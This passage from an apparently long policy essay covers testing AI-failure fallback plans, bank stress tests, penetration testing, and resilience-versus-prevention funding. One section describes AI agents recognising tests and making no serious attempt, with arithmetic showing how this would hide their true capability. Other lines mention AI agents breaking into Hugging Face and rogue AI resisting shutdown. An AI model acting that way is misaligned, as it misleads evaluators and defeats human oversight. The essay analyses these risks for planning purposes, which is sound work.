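Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to include this possibility in a risk estimate. Applied to the water company, their formula becomes:

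P(failure) = P(failure if the model is sound) × P(sound) + P(failure if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model omits a fatal dependency, meaning one that would certainly stop the supply during a real isolation. Using the upper bound of 0.03% as the failure rate for a sound model gives:

(0.0003 × 0.95) + (1 × 0.05) ≈ 5.03%

A million runs would reduce the estimated risk only to 5.00%. More than 99% of the risk comes from the possible omission, which more runs of the same model can't reveal.

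A live trial can reveal it. Suppose that a fatal dependency, if there is one, has an 80% chance of showing up during the two long live stages. If nothing shows up, the chance that the model omits one falls from 5% to:

(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95) ≈ 1%

The 5% and the 80% are guesses, and a company would struggle to measure the real values. Ord and colleagues accept that such probabilities are hard to estimate, and suggest looking at how often similar work has contained mistakes. They distinguish errors in the theory, the model and the calculation. The physics of water in pipes is well established, so the company should worry more about an error in the model, such as a missing login server, or in the calculation, such as a mistyped number.

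Experts make modelling errors too. In 1954, the designers of the American Castle Bravo nuclear bomb expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics but had left out a reaction that supplied much of the energy.

A second team's model would help only if that team also surveyed the site itself, since otherwise it might repeat the first team's omission.

### Banks that passed

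Bank supervisors have relied on simulated tests for years. In a stress test, they calculate whether a bank has enough capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) to survive a hypothetical crisis. In two well-known cases, a failure came shortly after a pass.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American home loans. Their regulator, OFHEO, ran a stress test every quarter from 2002, and both companies passed all 24 up to June 2008. That September, the government declared them insolvent and took control, in a rescue that cost $187.5 billion.

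In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), Frame, Gerardi and Willen reconstructed the part of OFHEO's stress test that covered the most common type of loan. OFHEO had built its model from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it, although lending practices had changed. During the crisis, four to five times as many borrowers defaulted as the model predicted. The test scenario was also too mild. In the scenario, house prices rose for two and a half years and then fell by 11%, whereas actual prices fell by 18%. The test also left out loans made after the test date, and loans made in 2007 and 2008 caused most of the damage.

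Frame and colleagues then calculated that updating the model regularly and including borrowers' credit scores and loan documents would have revealed a shortage of capital a year earlier. If the model had also included the actual fall in house prices, it would have revealed the shortage at the end of 2006, although nobody knew then how far prices would fall. The other updates needed no hindsight, but the law required OFHEO to publish every detail of the model, which made changes slow and cumbersome.

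Frame and colleagues don't think the mild scenario proves that the test was badly designed. A scenario harsh enough to prevent every failure might require so much capital that it cost more than it was worth. The water company makes the same trade-off when it prepares for 14 days instead of 90.

Dexia, a bank based in Belgium and France, passed the European bank stress test in July 2011, but governments had to bail it out in October (Club Finance HEC, 2014). The test covered 90 banks, according to the National Bank of Belgium's *KBC Bank and Dexia Capital Update* (2011). Banks needed core capital of at least 5% of their risk-weighted assets to pass, and the European Banking Authority (2011) wanted those that fell short to submit a plan by 15 October. Dexia didn't have to submit one.

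Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011) reports that the European Commission defended the test by saying that government debt markets had deteriorated since July. This may explain the result, but a pass that holds only until conditions get worse is of limited use for crisis planning.

The European Union's *Stress tests & Critical Infrastructure* (2014) examined how to extend stress testing beyond banks and nuclear plants. The *Handbook for Cyber Stress Tests* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, offers national authorities a version for cyberattacks. Supervisors who adopt stress testing will need to keep their models up to date and include equipment that companies plan to install.

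### Outside scenarios and surprised staff

A company that writes its own scenarios may choose problems it has already solved. European financial regulators try to prevent this through threat-led penetration tests, in which hired attackers use real criminals' methods against a bank's working systems. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the procedure:

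1. An outside company studies who might attack the bank and how, then proposes scenarios.
2. A small control team inside the bank selects at least three, and a public authority approves the report behind them.
3. The attackers work for at least 12 weeks. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that the test also covers later defences.
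4. Afterwards, the attackers and the bank's defenders go through the attack together.

The scenario writers are only partly independent, since the bank chooses which of their proposals to use. The rules also allow at most one scenario that isn't based on known threats. This keeps the tests realistic but leaves little room for an unprecedented attack by AI agents. The water company could ask one outside group to study past attacks on utilities and another to imagine attacks that nobody has tried.

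Only the control team, senior management and the people running the test know about it in advance. The European Commission argues that security staff who expected a test would probably be more alert than usual. This is plausible, but its regulation cites no measurements of the difference. The water company could measure it by announcing half its drills and comparing how long crews take to start the pump with and without warning. Supervisors and the hospital should still know about every live trial, because an unexpected interruption to the water supply could hurt someone.

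### Attackers who learn from the test

Suppose there are 20 equally likely ways for the water supply to fail, and the water company has tested and fixed 18. An accidental fault would hit one of the remaining two 10% of the time, but an attacker who knew which two were left could choose one every time. The company should therefore restrict access to the detailed results, and hire different testers from time to time so that they don't all look in the same places.

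Testing with AI attackers has another problem, because an AI agent may behave differently if it recognises a test. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues reported that leading language models could often tell test transcripts from ordinary use, although less accurately than people could. Newer models may be better at telling them apart.

An agent that recognises a test may not hold back, but if it does, its measured success rate could be far too low. Suppose an agent would succeed in half of its real attacks, but recognises 80% of tests and makes no serious attempt in those. It would succeed in only 10% of tests. It would have about a 12% chance of failing 20 tests in a row, and the company would then calculate an upper bound of 14% on a success rate that is really 50%. Recognising a test could also make an agent bolder, because it thinks nothing is real.

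The company could make its test network more realistic, with believable names, old files and ordinary traffic. It could compare the agent's success rate there with its rate on an obviously artificial copy. A large gap would suggest that the agent performs differently when it recognises a test. Little or no gap wouldn't rule this out, because the agent might have recognised both networks as tests. Human testers could try the same network as a further check.

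### Comparing predictions with real outages

Grid engineers learned how wrong a trusted model could be after a blackout hit western North America on 10 August 1996, affecting more than seven million people. Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999), in *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, simulated the blackout with the region's standard model, and the results didn't match the recordings. They had to add to the model and change its data before the simulation came close.

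*Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015) reports that the regional grid council then required power plants to undergo performance tests, with updates at least every five years, and that engineers used the results to check their models. Comparing the models with real events revealed errors that planners had missed, which is stronger evidence for the practice than a general argument would be.

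Because engineers had adjusted the model to fit one blackout, they had to check it against other events. The council, now called WECC, did this after several generators disconnected on 16 May 2014. The grid's frequency fell only to 59.72 Hz, well above the level at which load shedding usually starts. Small disturbances like this happen much more often than blackouts, so they give engineers more chances to find mistakes in the model.

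The water company can use burst pipes and short power cuts in the same way. Before looking at the records, engineers could use the model to predict how long a tank would last without its pump. If the model predicts nine hours and the tank emptied in six, they need to find out why. They would still have no real 14-day isolation to compare with, so this method can reveal errors in the model more easily than it can prove the model accurate.

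### When a pass expires

The company may also change its systems after the test. Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that somebody adds a dependency that breaks the isolation plan, such as a dosing program that checks its licence over the internet. The chance that the plan no longer works is then 22% after one year and 52% after three. European law requires selected banks to run threat-led tests at least every three years, which may be too infrequent for a company that often changes its software.

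Repeating all six stages after every change would cost too much, but the company can repeat the relevant ones. A new controller needs a bench test, a new crew needs a drill, and a new AI supplier calls for a fresh inventory and a short live isolation. CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* (2025) recommends routine tests of manual control, standby systems and software backups even when nothing has changed.

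The approval could be limited to what the tests showed. It might read, "In April, one station supplied 900 cubic metres a day for 14 days by hand, and all ten ran without outside connections for 48 hours." It would also list the equipment and software in use at the time, and would lapse if the company replaced anything on the list without repeating the relevant test.

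## Does resilience deserve priority over prevention, and who would pay for it?

Spare staff, relief valves and repeated tests cost money that a government could instead spend on stopping companies from building or releasing dangerous AI. Researchers disagree about whether resilience or prevention deserves priority, and the organisations that would need backups often do not create the risk.

### Three layers of defence

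Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg's *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020) offers a simple way to compare spending on prevention and resilience. In its model, prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps enough people alive to rebuild if it does. This definition of resilience is narrower than those used elsewhere, since a hospital generator or a black-start plan would mostly count as response.

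A threat causes extinction only if it gets through all three layers. Let c be the chance that prevention fails, g the chance that response then fails, and e the chance that resilience fails after both. The chance of extinction is:

p = c × g × e

With invented values of 10%, 30% and 20%, p is 0.6%. Halving any of the three halves the result.

| Change | Chance of a catastrophe | Chance of a global catastrophe | Chance of extinction |
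|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 0.6% |
| Prevention fails half as often | 5% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Response fails half as often | 10% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Resilience fails half as often | 10% | 3% | 0.3% |

Planners should therefore ask which layer's chance of failure they can halve for the least money. Sometimes strengthening one layer is nearly hopeless. For example, little could keep the damage from spreading after a large asteroid hit the Earth, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend on deflecting the asteroid and on securing food.

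They expect a large budget to do the most good when it is spread across the layers, because each improvement to the same layer tends to cost more than the last. Suppose halving the chance that a layer fails costs $1 billion the first time and $2 billion the second. Spending $3 billion on one layer then cuts the overall risk from 0.6% to 0.15%, while spending $1 billion on each of the three layers cuts it to 0.075%.

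The table also shows an advantage of prevention that the formula for extinction leaves out. Only prevention makes the original catastrophe less likely, and most catastrophes would do terrible damage without killing everyone.

### When one AI can defeat every layer

The multiplication is correct if g and e are the chances of failure after the earlier layers have failed. The result is wrong when planners estimate each layer's chance of failure as if it didn't depend on the others. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge leaving out interactions between layers. They also describe AI as a possible "agency risk", a deliberate actor that could anticipate people's plans for survival and respond to them.

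Suppose there is a 1% chance of an AI that can defeat all three layers, and that the original figures hold otherwise. The chance of extinction becomes:

0.01 + (0.99 × 0.006) ≈ 1.6%

This is more than twice the original estimate. Halving the resilience layer's failure rate against ordinary threats now reduces the total only to 1.3%, while halving the chance that such an AI exists reduces it to 1.1%.

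In this example, resilience fails after about 40% of global catastrophes instead of 20%. The resilience layer is as strong as before, but a quarter of the threats that reach it come from the AI that can defeat everything. A plan that copes well with ordinary disasters may therefore do much worse in the disasters where it is needed.

The layers can also fail together even without a brilliant adversary. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that prevention and recovery may depend on the same institutions and infrastructure. For example, one phone network might carry both the warning of an attack and the calls between repair crews.

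### The case for resilience first

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University make resilience their main policy for catastrophic risks in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They develop the argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), where the alternative to resilience is nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain dangerous AI capabilities.

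Nuclear nonproliferation works partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect rivals to match leading models within months. A government that wanted to keep control would need ever stricter measures, such as licences for new models and restrictions on those that anyone can download. A breakthrough that made training cheap could still defeat all these measures, and the damage would be much greater if society had relied on them and neglected its defences.

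They also cite the history of computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find some software flaws better than people do. Defenders used these tools to repair their own systems, and governments didn't have to restrict the tools. The transition was rough, and for a time 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping websites. The comparison is weaker for today's AI, because a person still had to exploit the flaws those tools found, while some models in AISI's tests could carry out a whole attack.

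Narayanan and Kapoor accept some controls, and think testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. Their case for resilience is strongest for misuse by people, where a government can often intervene after the model has been used but before harm is done, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the assumption in Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* that progress will be gradual. It predicts that within two to ten years AI will start improving itself and become capable enough to make Narayanan and Kapoor's estimates of its limits irrelevant. If that is right, the value of resilience depends on whether it would work against superhuman adversaries, which is still disputed.

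### Keeping options open and staying competitive

Governments might also want resilience for strategic reasons. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) address the fear that the first country to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental tasks, will gain a lasting advantage over its rivals. They propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it, so that it could avoid disaster and keep its options open whatever happened.

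The idea draws on the Cold War, when a country whose nuclear forces could survive a first strike had less reason to launch them at the first alarm. Similarly, a country that could withstand a rival's sudden lead in AI would have less reason to attack the rival's data centres or rush out an unsafe model.

However, a resilient AI industry could make a rogue AI harder to stop. Spare data centres and protected power supplies help the industry survive an attack, but they could also keep a rogue AI running when the government tries to shut it down. A government that followed this strategy would need to give its officials off switches that an enemy couldn't reach.

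Jackson makes an economic case that better-prepared countries could overtake early leaders in AI. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and leave little time to correct errors. AI agents make systems that already have both features faster and less predictable.

Suppose one country gains 100 units a year from AI and loses 40 to accidents. Another starts two years later with the same yearly gain but loses only 20 because it is better prepared. Eight years after the first country starts, each has a net gain of 480, and the better-prepared country then moves ahead. This assumes that the early leader can't use its head start to keep rivals out, though others in the race expect it to do that. Jackson also leaves out how gains and losses are divided within a country. A nation could have a net gain while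 its hospitals and water companies bore most of the losses.

### Failures that allow no recovery

The case for prioritising prevention starts with outcomes that no backup can reverse. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, and permanent disempowerment, in which people have no realistic way to regain influence over their future. Money spent on recovery would be wasted if any of these happened, while making them even slightly less likely could be worth a great deal.

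That argument doesn't show how likely these outcomes are. Sienicki and Sienicki give no probabilities and insist that each step from a harmful incident to a permanent loss needs its own evidence. People live in many places and can adapt, so even a global disaster might leave survivors who could rebuild.

Prevention and resilience also overlap when the risk is disempowerment. Disempowerment could happen gradually, without a disaster, as people hand more decisions to AI. It becomes permanent only if they lose the means to take those decisions back. Nurses who can still triage patients and officials who can still decide claims preserve some of those means, so paying for a fallback can be a form of prevention.

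Whether resilience or prevention deserves priority therefore depends on the kind of failure. A society can recover from a month without one company's models, and any of several suppliers might cause such an outage, so resilience is probably the better investment in that case. Prevention has the stronger claim to priority against an AI that could defeat every layer of defense, even though nobody knows how likely such an AI is.

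### Do backups encourage reckless deployment?

A company might take more risks with AI if it knows that hospitals and power grids can keep running without AI. Economists call this moral hazard and have studied it in other fields.

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that safer cars led Americans to drive less carefully, which cancelled out the benefit. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav used data on American seat-belt laws and reported in 2003 that seat belts reduced deaths, with no significant evidence that they made people drive less carefully. But in a 2002 study of 61 countries, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache found that explicit deposit insurance tended to make banking crises more likely, especially where institutions were weak.

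The difference may depend on who bears the loss. A careless driver with a seat belt can still be hurt, while a bank with insured deposits can take risks with money that somebody else will replace. An AI developer is more like the bank if its customers pay for both the damage and the backups. Neither study involved AI, so they can help identify where the problem might arise but not how large it would be.

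If a backup halves the harm from each incident, total harm rises only if incidents more than double. Drivers and banks would have to become much more reckless for that to happen. But a backup does nothing against a failure that allows no recovery, so taking more risk of such a failure makes society worse off. Governments should therefore not relax controls on the most dangerous systems, even if ordinary services have good fallbacks.

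Backups can also encourage caution. A hospital that can work without its AI supplier is freer to switch off a model that has started making mistakes, or to refuse an update it doesn't trust.

### Who bears the losses?

Narayanan and Kapoor consider it an advantage that resilience "does not impose costs on AI companies". They object to restricting companies for harm that other people might do with the companies' products. But without other rules, hospitals, utilities and taxpayers will usually have to pay for resilience. The objection that resilience shifts costs to the public is therefore at least partly right. It is strongest where the company's own system causes the harm, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

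A company will often spend too little on safety even if it calculates carefully. Suppose a $10 million safeguard would prevent an outage that has a 10% chance of happening. The outage would cost an AI company $20 million and its customers $200 million.

| Whose losses count | Expected saving | Is a $10 million safeguard worth buying? |
|---|---|---|
| The company's only | 0.1 × $20 million = $2 million | No |
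| Everyone's | 0.1 × $220 million = $22 million | Yes |

If the company bought the safeguard anyway, cheaper rivals might take its customers, because customers can't easily see how well it has prepared. Similarly, each government may leave the others to pay for work that protects everyone, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe as free-riding.

Narayanan and Kapoor add a political reason for underinvestment. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president acting alone can often restrict a few companies.

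### What the OpenAI Foundation has promised

AI companies and their owners have begun to pay for some of this work voluntarily. The largest reported promise is $25 billion from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns part of OpenAI. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* announced the promise when the foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion.

The OpenAI Foundation describes the money as an initial commitment across two programmes, one for life sciences and curing diseases and the other for AI resilience, but doesn't say how much each will get. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (March 2026), Taylor said the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, but that sum also covers jobs and community programmes.

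The clearest figure for resilience comes from *Resilience in the age of AI*, published around the start of June, in which Zaremba wrote that the foundation was "working to finalize" more than $130 million in grants. That is about 0.5% of the $25 billion, which is due "in the years ahead", with no end date. The grants were still in preparation, so the figure doesn't show how much had been paid.

The programme also defines resilience broadly. Zaremba lists biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. In the layered model, work on model safety is mostly prevention, and research on young people doesn't help services such as hospitals keep running during an outage. The $50 million for 163 community groups described in the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) comes from a separate fund.

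OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, another promise made in September, commits $1 billion to help essential services defend themselves, through subsidised access to its own cybersecurity products, training, technical support and partnerships. This could help a small water company find weaknesses in its software, but it could also make the company more dependent on OpenAI. The commitment also isn't equivalent to $1 billion in cash that could be spent on valves and operators.

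Another weakness of voluntary funding is that the foundation's wealth rises and falls with OpenAI's value, which a serious AI accident could reduce just when society needed the money. Other safety funding has similar ties. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, runs on a $36 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, and that the next wave of such grants depends on AI companies' stock market listings.

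### Four ways to share the cost

Governments could rely less on voluntary funding by changing who has to prepare and who has to pay.

| Remedy | What it does | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service standards | Require operators to deliver a minimum service without AI, and to prove it in tests | Operators, then their customers | Small operators may be unable to afford it |
| Liability | Makes companies pay for harm they cause to others | Companies and their insurers | Cause may be hard to prove; a company can't pay more than it has |
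| Public funding | Buys backups that no single company would pay for | Taxpayers, or AI companies through a levy | Governments may cut it after a few quiet years |
| Critical-infrastructure designation | Gives the AI sector a lead agency and ways to share information about threats | Government and the companies taking part | Doesn't by itself pay for a fallback |

Service standards suit hospitals and utilities because they set the level of service the public needs and let operators choose the cheapest way to provide it. British financial firms already have to set impact tolerances, which are limits on how much disruption to an important service is tolerable. But a standard for hospitals gives an AI developer no direct reason to make its models more reliable, unless hospitals require it in their contracts.

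Liability gives the developer a financial reason to add safeguards. In the earlier example, making the AI company pay 40% of its customers' losses would raise its own expected saving from the safeguard to $10 million, enough to pay for it. Insurers could spread the cost and charge safer companies lower premiums.

Liability works badly for the largest disasters. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm to society is $1 billion, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $50 million. If humanity went extinct, nobody could collect damages at all. American law partly addresses this problem for nuclear power by requiring reactor operators to buy insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident. Their total liability is capped, however, so the public may still bear losses above the cap.

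Public funding makes most sense for things everyone shares, such as food stores and black-start equipment. A levy on AI companies could pay for some of it, which would answer the complaint about shifting costs. Charging them for all of it would be harder to justify, since the same equipment also helps after storms and ordinary cyberattacks.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026) asks the US president to designate AI as critical infrastructure, which American law defines as systems so vital that losing them would seriously damage security, the economy or public health. CISA has proposed four tests for adding a sector:

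- Its assets provide common functions to the economy, government or society.
- Disrupting it would do debilitating harm.
- Existing rules don't adequately manage its risks.
- It would benefit from the coordination that designation brings.

The advocacy group argues that AI qualifies, partly because many services depend on models from a few companies. It cites a 2024 survey in which 64% of federal employees used AI at least several times a week. Frequent use doesn't prove that losing AI would be debilitating, since many employees might only work more slowly. A list of the services that would stop without AI would be better evidence.

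Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a lead agency to coordinate the sector and develop security standards. It separately asks Congress to let the executive branch set minimum security requirements, so a designation alone probably wouldn't let the government compel companies to prepare.

Designating AI as critical infrastructure would mainly protect its supply, but a hospital also needs to keep running if it loses access to AI. Protecting the supply could make officials more reluctant to shut down a dangerous system. A government that makes this designation should also require essential services to show how long they can run without AI.
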